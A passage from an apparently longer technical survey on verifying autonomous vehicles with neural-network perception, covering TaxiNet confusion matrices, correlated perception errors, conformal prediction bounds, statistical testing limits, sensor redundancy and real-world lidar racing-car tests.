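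Of the 11,108 images, 82.1 per cent pass the check. The failure probabilities in the table below are calculated here from the published tables, assuming that the system always obtains an acceptable image.

| | All images | Images that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Correct position class | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Correct heading class | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Average position error | 1.185 m | 1.07 m |
| Average heading error | 7.86° | 6.39° |
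| Right heading mistaken for left | 10.7% | 4.8% |
| Heading failure within two steps | 0.98% | 0.43% |
| Either failure within 30 steps | about 48% | about 28% |

The check more than halves the probability of failing in two steps, although it improves accuracy by only a few percentage points. This is mainly because it removes over half of the cases in which the network mistakes right for left, the error that matters most for this failure.

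### Fast estimates and slow confidence intervals

PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds to calculate the probability of leaving the taxiway within 30 steps. It treats the measured probabilities as exact, but another set of images would have given slightly different ones. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also used FACT, which computes a confidence interval for the probability of failure.

FACT treats every entry in the tables as an unknown. It derives a formula for the failure probability in terms of these unknowns, then searches for the formula's smallest and largest values with each unknown kept within the range the image counts allow. The formula for two steps is the product of the two sums above, plus the corresponding terms for left turns. The formula grows quickly with each further step, and FACT could not analyze more than four steps within two hours.

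Even that required the researchers to leave out every transition that had not occurred in the data, such as mistaking a left heading for a right one. In one comparison, this reduced the computing time from 141 to 6 seconds and hardly changed the interval. However, the interval is then calculated on the assumption that those errors cannot happen.

### Whether the images are representative

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the test images are independent samples of what the camera will record in operation, and that conditions do not change over time. Calinescu, Imrie and others, who developed the method the study builds on, give the example of an outdoor vision system trained in summer and used in winter, when snow has changed the landscape. The probabilities in the table would then still describe summer conditions.

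Sorting the states into classes can also make the table inaccurate, even if the weather stays the same. When an aircraft is close to the border between "centre" and "right", a small estimation error is enough to put it in the wrong class. If most of the test images for a class come from its middle, the table underestimates the error rate for an aircraft that rolls along the border. The aircraft may also stay near the border for several steps, which makes several errors in a row more likely.

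The TaxiNet chain also multiplies position and heading probabilities as if the two errors were independent, although both estimates come from the same image. In the second step above, the main term is 0.339 × 0.107 = 0.036. If the network mistook right for left only in images where it also placed the aircraft in the centre, the term would be 0.107, and the failure probability would nearly triple to 2.8 per cent. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that a single table for both quantities would be more precise. It would have 15 rows and 15 columns, so 225 cells would have to be filled from the same set of images.

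### Glare lasts longer than one image

Multiplying 0.266 by 0.037 also assumes that the second error is independent of the first. Suppose instead that glare causes all the second errors. It is present in 3.7 per cent of images at every position and always leads to a right turn. The probability of a wrong turn in each state is then the same as before. But glare at the first step is usually still there at the second, and if it lasts for both steps, every run with glare fails. The failure probability is then 3.7 per cent instead of 0.98 per cent, almost four times as high. The confusion matrix does not show this difference because it counts each image separately.

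The difference can be far larger in a faster loop. For example, a car might take 20 images per second and overlook an obstacle in 5 per cent of them.

| How the errors occur | At least one error in a second | Errors in all 20 images |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 64% | about 10⁻²⁶ |
| In gaps of one second on average | 10% | 1.9% |
| Throughout 5% of drives, otherwise never | 5% | 5% |

If the car crashes only when it overlooks the obstacle for a whole second, assuming that errors are independent from one image to the next makes the risk look negligible when it may be several per cent. The assumption exaggerates the risk if a single missed image is enough to cause a crash. It is therefore not always conservative, and an engineer has to know which kind of failure the vehicle is prone to before using it.

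TaxiNet's run-time check is affected too. The check rejects 17.9 per cent of images, so if rejections are independent, the probability of ten in a row is about 3 in 100 million. Păsăreanu and colleagues take the low probability of aborting as evidence that the mechanism works well. But ten images taken in quick succession through the same glare are likely to fail for the same reason. In the worst case, the system would abort in almost 18 per cent of attempts to get an acceptable image. The model also keeps the aircraft in the same place while the camera tries again, whereas a real aircraft would keep rolling.

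### Error models with memory

A perception error model can represent lasting errors by making the probability of an error depend on the previous image's result. The simplest version has two states, "detected" and "missed", and a probability of switching from each to the other. In the two-state model behind the second row of the table above, the image after a miss has a 95 per cent chance of also being missed, so a run of misses lasts 20 images on average.

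Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues used two-state models to test the driving software Apollo in a simulator in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). They gave Apollo a list of surrounding objects instead of sensor data and removed objects from the list according to the model. When the car followed another vehicle, detecting that vehicle more often reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75 per cent. The length of the gaps in detection mattered much more, and the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate if every gap was short.

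The result was different for a pedestrian crossing the road. The researchers had Apollo detect the pedestrian in every frame but sometimes lose track and treat the same person as a new object. The more often this happened, the less safe the car became. When it happened in about half of the frames, Apollo could not estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake, much like Uber's software in the Tempe crash. Frequent short interruptions are therefore dangerous when the car has to predict where an obstacle is going, but harmless when the obstacle is already in its path.

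In another test, the pedestrian stood still in the middle of the road, and Apollo failed even when it received the pedestrian's exact position. Piazzoni and colleagues attribute this failure to the driving software, so better perception would not have prevented it.

These first models were handmade. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, fitted their models to data from nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 recorded drives in Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. They ran Apollo's perception software on the recordings and compared the objects it found with the ones people had labelled. The area around the car was divided into zones 10 metres deep and 30 degrees wide, each with four levels of visibility, because a lorry can hide a cyclist. For every combination, the model has two switching probabilities and five numbers that describe the error in distance and direction.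 The probability of losing a detected object, for example, is

(detected, then missed) / (detected, then missed + detected, then detected again),

where each term is a count of consecutive labelled moments. Some combinations have little or no data, so a smoothing method draws their values towards those of neighbouring zones.

They then simulated three driving scenarios 500 times for each set of sensors. The table gives the share of runs in which the car came within 1 metre of the other vehicle or the pedestrian, which the researchers consider as serious as a collision.

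| Sensors | Pedestrian crosses | Following a vehicle | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front camera | 99.2% | 61.6% | 59.0% |
| Lidar | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Camera, lidar and radar | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The camera model detected the crossing pedestrian about as often as the lidar model did. It failed because it got the pedestrian's position wrong, so Apollo did not predict the collision. The result applies to Apollo's software with one front camera and is only weak evidence about other camera systems.

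The model's memory is also limited. It covers whether the car detects an object, but not the position error. The model draws a new position error at every step, so it cannot represent one that stays constant within a drive but varies between drives. The probability that a gap in detection ends is the same after ten seconds as after half a second, which fits a flickering detector better than glare from a low sun. The nuScenes labels are half a second apart, so the switching probabilities contain no information about shorter gaps.

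Piazzoni and colleagues write that an error model is valid only if the car behaves as it would with its real sensors and perception software. Checking this for a model fitted to real data would require physical tests. They say that comparing the size and distribution of the errors is simpler but arguably less effective.

These studies used simulation, but a model checker can also handle memory. Adding a variable for "glare" or "no glare" to the TaxiNet chain would double its 15 combinations of position and heading to 30, which is still a tiny problem. The data are harder to obtain, because engineers would need a separate table for images with glare and recordings of consecutive images that show how often glare begins and how long it lasts.

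### Choosing a controller to suit the errors

So far the controller has been fixed, but engineers can also use the table to design one. *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2022) describes a method called DeepDECS, which represents some of the controller's decisions as unknowns in the Markov chain and searches for values that meet the safety requirements.

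DeepDECS also uses run-time checks, but it gives their results to the controller instead of discarding images that fail. One check tests whether the network's confidence is at least 80 per cent, and another tests whether the network is locally robust at that input. With n checks, the results can combine in 2ⁿ ways, each with its own confusion matrix. The controller can then act more cautiously on an estimate that failed both checks than on one that passed them.

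*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024), the journal version, applies this to a simulated robot that travels between waypoints and may collide with another moving machine. At each waypoint, a network predicts whether the robot is on a collision course, and the controller decides whether to wait. The probability that the robot completes its journey without a collision must be at least 0.9. The network recognised 91 per cent of the collision courses but only 78 per cent of the safe ones. For safe courses, it was right 95 per cent of the time when its confidence passed the check and 50 per cent of the time when it did not.

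With one check there are four unknowns, the probabilities of waiting after each combination of prediction and check result. The researchers tried every combination of values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which makes 14,641 controllers, and used PRISM to analyse each one. The search took less than an hour on a laptop for each combination of checks they tested. In a second application, deciding when to alert an inattentive driver, controllers designed as if the network were always right met neither of the two requirements.

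Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding a check can never make the best available controller worse, because the controller can ignore a useless check. This holds if the probabilities are exact, but each added check splits the test images into twice as many groups, so each table is estimated from fewer images. They also note that the formula that turns the counts into probabilities is strictly valid only as the number of test images grows without limit.

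The robot's network receives five numbers, such as the other machine's speed and relative position, and the driver-monitoring network receives measurements such as heart rate and steering angle. Neither application uses camera images. Running both checks took up to 110 milliseconds per prediction, which is fast enough to monitor a driver but too slow for a braking loop that receives a new image every 50 milliseconds.

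If conditions change, engineers can repeat the whole procedure with new data. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) describes a robot that does this during operation. The robot uses two copies of the relevant components, one active and one inactive, so that updating the network does not interrupt its work.

### Separate tables for distance and environment

A single table for a pedestrian detector would combine people 10 metres away with people 80 metres away. Suppose a detector finds 99 per cent of pedestrians within 20 metres and 60 per cent of those further away, and the test images are split evenly between the two groups. The table would give a detection probability of about 80 per cent. But a car that needs 25 metres to stop has to detect pedestrians from at least that far away, where the probability is only 60 per cent, so the average makes the car look safer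 than it is.

Badithela and co-authors therefore make the confusion matrix depend on distance. According to Mitra and colleagues, Badithela and co-authors also use matrices whose classes are statements about the scene rather than the detector's categories, and they analyse a car that meets a pedestrian in a city. If the relevant statement is "there is a pedestrian ahead", missing one person in a group of three need not count as an error, because the car brakes for the other two.

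A tool called PACTI works in the opposite direction. An engineer specifies how likely the whole system must be to meet its requirement, and PACTI derives a table that the detector has to match or improve on. The table is a probabilistic perception contract. Unlike the contracts in the previous section, it allows occasional errors that lead to a failure.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson et al., 2025) builds a separate table for each environmental condition, such as a type of lighting, and each table gives its own Markov chain. In the glare example, the chain for glare is certain to fail after two steps and the chain without glare never fails. Weighting the chains by how often each condition occurs gives the correct 3.7 per cent, where the combined table gave 0.98.

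Separate chains can also model a journey through changing conditions. If an aircraft rolls from sunlight into the shadow of a terminal, the probabilities of its states at the end of the sunny stretch become the starting probabilities for the shaded one. The errors within each condition must still be independent, and engineers must know which conditions to separate. If a table for "sunny" mixes images with the sun behind the aircraft and images with the sun ahead, the glare problem returns within that table. Other researchers replace each probability with an interval and compare the resulting model with data from deployment.

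## What a finite sample of images can establish

A reachability proof needs a limit on the perception error. No finite sample of images can establish one with certainty, because the next image may produce a larger error than any before it. A statistical method called conformal prediction gives a limit that holds with a chosen probability, for a network of any size and errors that follow any distribution.

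### Ranking the errors

Engineers first run the network on n calibration images, which have known ground truth and played no part in training. They sort the n errors from smallest to largest and choose a risk α, such as 0.01. The bound is the error at rank

r = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. A new error then lies within the bound with a probability of at least 1 − α.

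Suppose nine images give errors of 3, 5, 8, 9, 12, 14, 20, 31 and 60 centimetres, and the accepted risk is 20 per cent. The bound is the eighth-smallest error, 31 centimetres. If a new image is of the same kind as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It exceeds 31 centimetres only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 20 per cent.

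A smaller risk requires more images. For a risk of 1 per cent, 98 images give a rank of 99, but there are only 98 errors, so the method gives no finite bound. With 99 images, the bound is the largest error in the sample.

Errors are "of the same kind" here if they are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability distribution is the same in whatever order they are listed. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are errors on images from a single foggy morning, even though one large error makes others more likely. The new image must come from that morning too, because an image from a sunny afternoon would break exchangeability.

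The stated probability is also an average over all the calibration samples the engineers might have drawn, as Yang, Pappas and colleagues (2023) state explicitly in *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction*. With 99 images and a risk of 1 per cent, about 37 per cent of samples give a bound that covers less than 99 per cent of future errors, and 5 per cent give one that covers less than 97 per cent. With 9,999 images, the actual coverage is nearly always between 98.8 and 99.2 per cent.

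### From single images to whole runs

In a control loop, every error during a run has to stay within the bound, because after the first violation the vehicle may be outside the reachable set. A car that takes 20 images per second takes 320 in 16 seconds. If each error has a 99 per cent probability of being within its bound, and the errors are independent, all 320 are within it in only 4 per cent of runs.

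To get 99 per cent coverage of a whole run of 320 steps, engineers can split the 1 per cent risk equally, allowing each step a risk of 0.01/320. The probabilities of violation at the steps then add up to at most 1 per cent, whether or not the errors are independent. But a risk this small requires at least 31,999 calibration images. If the steps differ systematically, for instance because the car is closer to an obstacle at step 300 than at step 1, each step needs its own 31,999 images. The engineers then have to record 31,999 runs, with over 10 million images in total.

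Treating each run as one sample requires far fewer images. Engineers record the largest error in each run and rank these maxima instead of the individual errors. For 99 per cent coverage, 99 runs, or 31,680 images, are enough. The runs have to be exchangeable, but the images within a run don't. Runs are exchangeable if each starts from a state drawn at random from the same set, with the same controller and in the same conditions.

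The drawback is that a single bound covers all steps, and the worst moment of a bad run can determine it. With 99 runs, the bound is the largest error in the data set, but with 999 runs it is the 990th smallest of the runs' maximum errors, so nine very bad runs no longer affect it.

### Different bounds for different states

If the network is accurate in most states and poor in a few, a single error bound will be too loose for most states. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) divide the states into regions and compute a bound for each, using the largest error that each run makes inside the region. They split the risk between regions instead of time steps. Like a perception contract, the result allows larger errors in some states than in others, but it holds only with a given probability.

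The researchers tested this in simulation on a weak car driving up a hill. The network estimates the car's position from an image, while the controller receives the exact speed. Each run has 90 steps, and the target was 95 per cent coverage. Of the 4,000 runs, the researchers used 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to compute the bounds and 2,000 to test them. Splitting the risk among the 90 steps would have required at least 1,799 runs to compute the bounds, more than the 1,500 they used, while splitting it among seven regions requires only 139.

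A search algorithm placed the borders between regions. It gave more weight to regions that the car visits often and to errors early in the run, because an early error widens the reachable set at every later step. The software then computed reachable sets, allowing any error within each region's bound.

| Error bound | Widest reachable set | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| One for all states | 0.939 | 1,066 s |
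| One for each time step | 0.225 | 1,044 s |
| One for each of three regions | 0.203 | 2,084 s |
| One for each of seven regions | 0.115 | 5,249 s |

With a single bound, the car's computed position could be anywhere on half of the 1.8-unit track. The method by Cleaveland and co-authors, which has a bound for each time step, also ranks whole runs, but it first multiplies the error at each step by a weight. Using regions halves the width but takes five times the computing time. When a reachable set crosses a border between regions, the software has to follow each part separately, and the number of branches grows.

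Geng, Waite and colleagues let the risk differ between regions and merged similar branches in a follow-up, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025). They applied the method to a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using 21 lidar beams. A neural network and a particle filter estimate the car's heading and distance from a reference path, and the controller always steers fully left or fully right. From 4,000 runs of 50 steps, again with a target of 95 per cent, they proved that the car stays at least 20.95 centimetres from the walls. The computation took 212.5 hours.

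Here the regions made little difference. The best result with time-based bounds was 19.99 centimetres in 198 hours, and the total area of the reachable sets shrank by only half a per cent. This may be because all the runs reach the difficult corner at about the same time, so a bound that varies with time captures much of the same pattern. Merging helped more. Lowering the limit from 300 branches per step to 100 let the software prove the same distance in 109 hours. Lowering it to 25 cut the time to 49 hours, but the software could then prove only 9 centimetres.

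The same 4,000 runs support a much stronger statement without any reachability analysis. If a new run is exchangeable with them, the probability that the car comes closer to a wall than in any of them is at most 1 in 4,001, compared with the 1 in 20 that the proof allows.

Waite and colleagues mention other uses for reachable sets, such as monitoring a vehicle in operation and planning around other vehicles. But exchangeability does not allow engineers to measure the errors once and then verify a different controller against them, though that reuse is the main attraction of a separate error bound.

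### A new controller receives different images

A controller influences which states the vehicle visits and therefore which images the camera records. Waite and colleagues keep the controller fixed, so their old and new runs are exchangeable. They leave data from a different controller to future work.

Suppose a cautious controller keeps a car within 30 centimetres of the lane centre, where the network's errors never exceed 20 centimetres. The conformal bound computed from these runs is then at most 20 centimetres, which seems accurate enough for a faster controller. But the faster controller lets the car drift 70 centimetres from the centre, where the errors reach 60 centimetres, so the bound no longer holds. The engineers can record new runs and compute a new bound, but if the faster controller is unsafe, they have to change it and start again. This process may never produce a controller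 that is safe under the bound computed from its own runs.

If the controller uses the bound to choose its commands, adding the bound changes the controller. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) encounter this problem in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* with a shield, a program that blocks dangerous commands. They simulated the taxiing task with a small wheeled robot and divided its positions and headings into 15 classes. Conformal prediction turns the network's output into a set of classes that should contain the true class with probability 95, 99 or 99.5 per cent. The shield allows a command only if it is acceptable for every class in the set.

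Scarbro and colleagues took 5,500 images with the robot at random places on the taxiway, and used 15 per cent of them for calibration. A shielded robot visits the classes in different proportions from those in this sample, because the shield steers it away from some of them. The researchers acknowledge that their safety guarantee for single commands would require calibration data from the shielded robot's own runs. They propose alternating between simulation and recalibration, but have not investigated whether this would establish the guarantee.

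Their experiments also show that larger sets made failures rarer but left the robot stuck more often, because the shield more often found no command that was acceptable for every class in the set. At 95 per cent coverage, the robot completed its run more often than with a shield that used only the network's single best answer. At higher coverage levels, it completed fewer runs because it got stuck so often.

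The shield's long-term guarantee would be weak even with exact perception. If each allowed command carries a risk of at most λ, the theorem bounds the probability of failure over k steps by 1 − (1 − λ)ᵏ, provided the robot never gets stuck. For λ = 0.1, the strictest value in the experiments, this bound is 96 per cent after 30 steps.

### Calibrating at every state

A bound that holds at every state separately does not depend on which states the controller visits. Yang and colleagues compute such a bound for a simulated lidar car in a corridor 1.5 metres wide. They place a grid over the states and, at each grid point j, collect many readings with fresh sensor noise to obtain a conformal bound Eⱼ. For the states between grid points, they add a margin:

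error ≤ maxⱼ Eⱼ + (L_p L_q + 1)ε.

Here ε is the largest distance from any state to the nearest grid point, L_p limits how fast the sensor reading changes with the state, and L_q limits how fast the estimate changes with the reading. If L_p L_q is 20 and ε is 1 centimetre, the margin is 21 centimetres.

Yang and colleagues use the bound in a measurement-robust barrier function to restrict the car's commands. In their work, using the bound to choose commands does not invalidate it.

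The margin requires a finite L_p, but lidar readings can violate this condition because a reading jumps when the beam passes the end of a wall, no matter how little the car has moved. The method also needs a source of unlimited readings for the same state, which in practice means a simulator.

The guarantee also weakens with time. It holds with probability 1 − α for one interval between control updates and (1 − α)ᵐ for m intervals. If α is 1 per cent, that probability falls to 4 per cent after 320 intervals. Keeping it at 99 per cent for all 320 intervals would take almost 32,000 readings at every grid point, which would cancel the saving from ranking whole runs.

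In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019), Dean, Matni and colleagues had already relied on sampling the states densely. They too assume that both the images and the network's estimates change smoothly with the state.

*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to calibrate object detectors for robots that navigate among obstacles, which stays valid when the robot's own decisions change the states it visits. A simple way to get this property is to treat a whole room as one sample and record the largest error from any position in it, because that maximum doesn't depend on the robot's path. With 99 randomly chosen rooms, the largest of the 99 maxima bounds the error at every position in a new room with a probability of at least 99 per cent. This guarantee requires the rooms to be exchangeable and the engineers to find the worst position in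 each.

All these methods need the ground truth for every calibration image. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes this as a limitation unless precise measurements are available or a photorealistic simulator supplies the data. Errors in simulation may differ from the real ones.

### Testing without a single failure

Engineers can also skip the error bound and simply count how often the whole system fails. If the system fails in each trial with probability p, it passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this probability drops to 5 per cent. For large n, that gives

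p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Trials, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 quadcopter landings | 26% |
| 30 simulated aircraft landings | 9.5% |
| 4,000 runs | 0.075% |
| 3,000 hours | 10⁻³ per hour |
| 3 billion hours | 10⁻⁹ per hour |

The first two rows use the perfect records from the landing experiments with inverse and refined perception contracts. Both records are compatible with failure rates too high to accept in service.

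The last row corresponds to a common target for catastrophic failures in civil aviation. Three billion hours is about 340,000 years. A million vehicles operating day and night would take about four months to accumulate that many hours, but they would all have to use the same software throughout and would expose the public to a system whose safety was still unproven. A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Correcting the fault then creates a new system, so strictly the count begins again.

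The trials also have to be independent, so twenty images from the same second count as little more than one trial. Even if TaxiNet's 11,108 test images were all independent and it had made no dangerous error on them, the upper bound on its dangerous error rate would be 0.027 per cent per image. At 20 images per second, that allows a dangerous error about every three minutes.

These limits were known long before learned perception. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical testing could not establish the very low failure rates required of life-critical software. They found that models that extrapolate from the rate at which testing uncovers faults also needed too much testing.

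Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which combines test results with prior beliefs. For someone who starts with almost no evidence, t hours without a failure give only about an even chance of another t hours without one. A thousand hours without a failure are therefore very little evidence that the next million will be free of failures. Stronger prior evidence would shorten the test, but somebody has to justify that evidence too.

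### Simulating rare errors more often

Simulation can make failures more frequent and then correct for having done so. This technique, importance sampling, draws perception errors from an altered distribution q instead of the original distribution p. Each failure then counts only in proportion to how likely its errors were originally:

failure rate ≈ (1/N) Σ p(eᵢ)/q(eᵢ), summed over the runs that failed,

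where N is the number of runs and eᵢ is the sequence of errors in run i.

Suppose a detector misses an obstacle in 5 per cent of images, independently each time, and the car crashes if it misses five in a row. The probability of a crash is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million, so ordinary simulation would need some 3 million runs to produce one crash on average. If the simulated detector instead misses 80 per cent of the time, about a third of the runs end in a crash. Weighting each crash by (0.05/0.8)⁵, or roughly one in a million, corrects for the higher miss rate. A thousand such runs are enough to estimate the original crash rate to within about 5 per cent.

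Real systems have no such obvious choice of q, because the dangerous errors depend on where the vehicle is. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2023), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling of Perception Error Models*, learn a distribution that depends on the state. They replace the camera and detector with a perception error model and repeatedly adjust the sampling towards errors that lead to failure. They tested the method on an automatic braking system with a camera-based obstacle detector and obtained accurate failure probabilities from a modest number of simulations. How well the method learned depended on how they measured a run's closeness to failure.

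This accuracy assumes that the error model is correct. If the detector in the example still missed 5 per cent of images, but had a 90 per cent chance of missing the next image after each miss, five misses in a row would be about 100,000 times as likely. But a thousand simulated runs with the independent model would still give an estimate of 3 in 10 million, with the same narrow margin of error. Importance sampling reduces the number of simulated runs needed, but engineers still need enough recorded images to determine how errors occur, including errors too rare to appear in a small data set.

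### Redundant sensors

If three sensors each fail once in a thousand hours, and the vehicle is in danger only when all three fail in the same hour, multiplying the rates gives 10⁻⁹ per hour, provided the failures are independent. Engineers could then verify each sensor's failure rate with 3,000 failure-free hours, about four months, instead of testing the whole system for 340,000 years.

Fog can affect a camera and a lidar at the same time. If each misses 1 per cent of obstacles and the misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle in 1 of 10,000 cases. If fog is present in 0.5 per cent of cases and always blinds both, each sensor can still miss 1 per cent overall, but both miss the obstacle in about 50 of 10,000 cases. A third sensor that the same fog blinds would hardly change this figure, although multiplying the three miss rates would give a risk of one in a million.

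Even a weak correlation matters when failures are rare. For two sensors with the same failure probability p and a correlation of ρ between their failures,

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two sensors each fail with probability 0.001 and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million cases. A correlation of only 0.01 raises this to 11 in a million. Butler and Finelli objected to assuming independence in systems that run several separately written programs side by side. Testing cannot show that such programs fail independently at very low rates, because it would have to measure how often they fail together, which takes as many trials as testing the complete system.

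Sensors that work on different physical principles share fewer causes of failure. Low sun can blind two cameras that face the same way but has much less effect on a radar. However, the sensors usually feed the same software. In the Tempe crash, the radar and lidar worked, but this shared software failed. Two networks can also share gaps in their training data.

Engineers can test a known common cause separately. If fog is present in 0.5 per cent of cases, it adds at most one in a million to the probability of a joint failure, provided both sensors fail together in no more than 1 of 5,000 foggy cases. Showing this takes 15,000 failure-free trials in fog, compared with 3 million in ordinary traffic. For a common cause that nobody has identified, such as an unfamiliar object that both networks overlook, engineers would still need the 3 million trials.

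## How the guarantees fare on real sensors and in changed conditions

A safety proof rules out crashes only if the real sensor behaves like the one in the model. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) proved that a one-tenth-scale racing car would take a hallway bend without hitting a wall, then tested the proof by driving the car through a real hallway of the same dimensions.

### The proof for an ideal lidar

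The car steers by lidar alone. Ten times a second, a neural network turns the scan directly into a steering angle of up to 15 degrees to either side. The throttle stays constant, and the car reaches about 2.4 metres per second.

The sensor model calculates each reading from the positions of the walls and assumes every beam returns. At a right-angled bend, a beam may hit any of four walls, depending on its direction. Readings from beams almost parallel to a wall are the hardest to bound. The hallway is 1.5 metres wide, so from the middle, a beam at 80 degrees from the perpendicular measures 4.3 metres and one at 81 degrees measures 4.8. One degree of uncertainty in the car's heading therefore makes this reading uncertain by almost half a metre.

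If the uncertainty extends across a corner, the beam could hit either of two walls, and the software has to follow both cases. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of beams, so Ivanov and colleagues mostly used 21 of the scanner's 1,081 beams. With 41 beams, two of the 100 parts of the proof did not finish within 24 hours, and they could not verify either of the two controllers with 61 beams. The neural network accounted for about a tenth of the computing time, and most of the rest went into the equations for the car and especially the lidar.

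Ivanov and colleagues trained twelve controllers that take 21 beams as input, six with DDPG and six with TD3, two algorithms that learn by trial and error in simulation. The car starts anywhere in a strip 20 centimetres wide in the middle of the hallway and must stay at least 30 centimetres from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to take one bend. The verification tool, Verisig, proved this for seven controllers, ran out of time on four, and crashed on the last one.

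### Ten runs with each controller

The real hallway had reflective surfaces that could deflect the laser. The researchers covered most of them and drove the car ten times with each controller, then uncovered them and repeated the runs.

| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| TD3, five with a proof | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3, one without a proof | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
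| DDPG, two with a proof | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG, four without a proof | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| All twelve | 109 of 120 | 76 of 120 |

The seven controllers with a proof crashed in 6 of 70 runs with the surfaces covered and in 23 of 70 with them uncovered. One of them crashed in all ten of its uncovered runs. The proofs are still correct, but they do not apply to a lidar that loses beams. According to Ivanov and colleagues, lidar faults also caused the crashes in the covered hallway, because some faults remained after the surfaces were covered.

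They conclude from the covered runs that verification is strongly correlated with safe performance. But in those runs, controllers without a proof did about as well (45 safe runs out of 50) as controllers with one (64 out of 70). The covered runs are better evidence that the lidar model is fairly accurate when little is reflected. In the uncovered hallway, the training algorithm predicted safety much better than whether a controller had a proof.

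The effort needed for a proof was somewhat more informative. Verisig had to divide the starting strip into pieces, and needing smaller pieces suggests that a controller is more sensitive to its input. The five controllers that Verisig could verify with 5-millimetre pieces were safe in 45 of 50 uncovered runs, while the two that needed 2-millimetre pieces were safe in 2 of 20. But two controllers that Verisig could not verify even with 1-millimetre pieces were each safe in 8 of 10 runs, so piece size is not a reliable test either.

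When a surface deflects a beam, the scanner detects nothing in that direction, as if the wall had a gap. To check whether such gaps explained the crashes, Ivanov and colleagues removed five random beams near the bend in simulation. Two DDPG controllers were then safe in 24 and 51 per cent of runs, and two TD3 controllers in 75 and 83 per cent. On the real car, with the surfaces uncovered, the same four had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 of 10 runs.

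Covering the surfaces prevented 33 of the 44 crashes without changing the controllers or the car. This is good evidence that perception is the weakest link, at least for this car. The researchers then tried to train a controller to cope with missing beams, but failed with the algorithms they used.

### Learning which beams go missing

Engineers can also add the faults to the sensor model. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Robey and colleagues, 2023) combines an ideal model of the sensor with a noise model learned from data. Engineers can then use the same ideal model in several places, each with its own noise model.

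They distinguish benign noise from adversarial noise. Let Δ(s) be the difference between the actual and the ideal reading at state s. Noise is benign if Δ changes slowly from one state to the next. Dim light, for example, can change an image a lot, but the change is much the same wherever the car is. (The formal definition sets no limit on how fast Δ may change, so taken literally it would make all bounded noise benign.) A deflected lidar beam is adversarial, even though nobody is attacking the car, because a tiny movement of the car can make the reading jump from 1 metre to the maximum range of 5 metres.

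A generative network can learn benign noise, but its output is continuous, so it cannot reproduce such a jump. It would also generate readings of 2, 3 and 4 metres, which the lidar never returns and the proof would have to cover. Waite and colleagues therefore train a classifier c that predicts, for each beam i, whether it will go missing:

reading i = the ideal distance if cᵢ = 0, and 5 metres if cᵢ = 1.

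Ivanov and colleagues trained the classifier on scans from 115 real runs of their car. They had no record of the car's actual positions, so they estimated them from the scans using the ideal lidar model. Errors in these estimates may have affected the training labels. They used all 115 runs for training, which left none for testing.

Even on the training data, the classifier used in the proof got all 21 beams right in only 87 per cent of scans. The largest classifier reached 100 per cent but was too large for Verisig to handle. The researchers also simulated the twelve controllers with the learned noise and compared the results with the real runs.

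| Controller | Safe on the real car | Safe in simulation with learned noise |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, small, first | 0% | 16% |
| DDPG, small, second | 20% | 31% |
| DDPG, large, second | 40% | 88% |
| DDPG, large, third | 0% | 29% |
| The other eight | 80 to 90% | 64 to 98% |

Waite and colleagues consider the crash rates in simulation and on the real car very close, but their main text compares only four controllers. Across all twelve, the two rates differ by about 15 percentage points on average. More worryingly, the four controllers that crashed most often all looked safer in simulation than on the real car. With only ten real runs per controller, some of the differences could be due to chance, but the one between 40 and 88 per cent is very unlikely to be.

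The researchers then added a small network that turns a noisy scan back into an ideal one, and proved that one of the TD3 controllers takes the bend safely with the learned noise. The proof required 8,236 pieces, most of them a fortieth of a millimetre wide, and would have taken about 24,600 hours if they were run one after another. The proof with the ideal lidar had taken about 90 hours for the same controller and a similar requirement.

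Waite and colleagues left a test on the real car to future work, so it is unknown whether the extra network prevents crashes. Such a test would need many runs, because the controller had already been safe in nine of ten uncovered runs without the extra network. The noise model also applies only to that hallway, because it predicts missing beams from the car's position, and new metal fittings on a wall would change where beams go missing.

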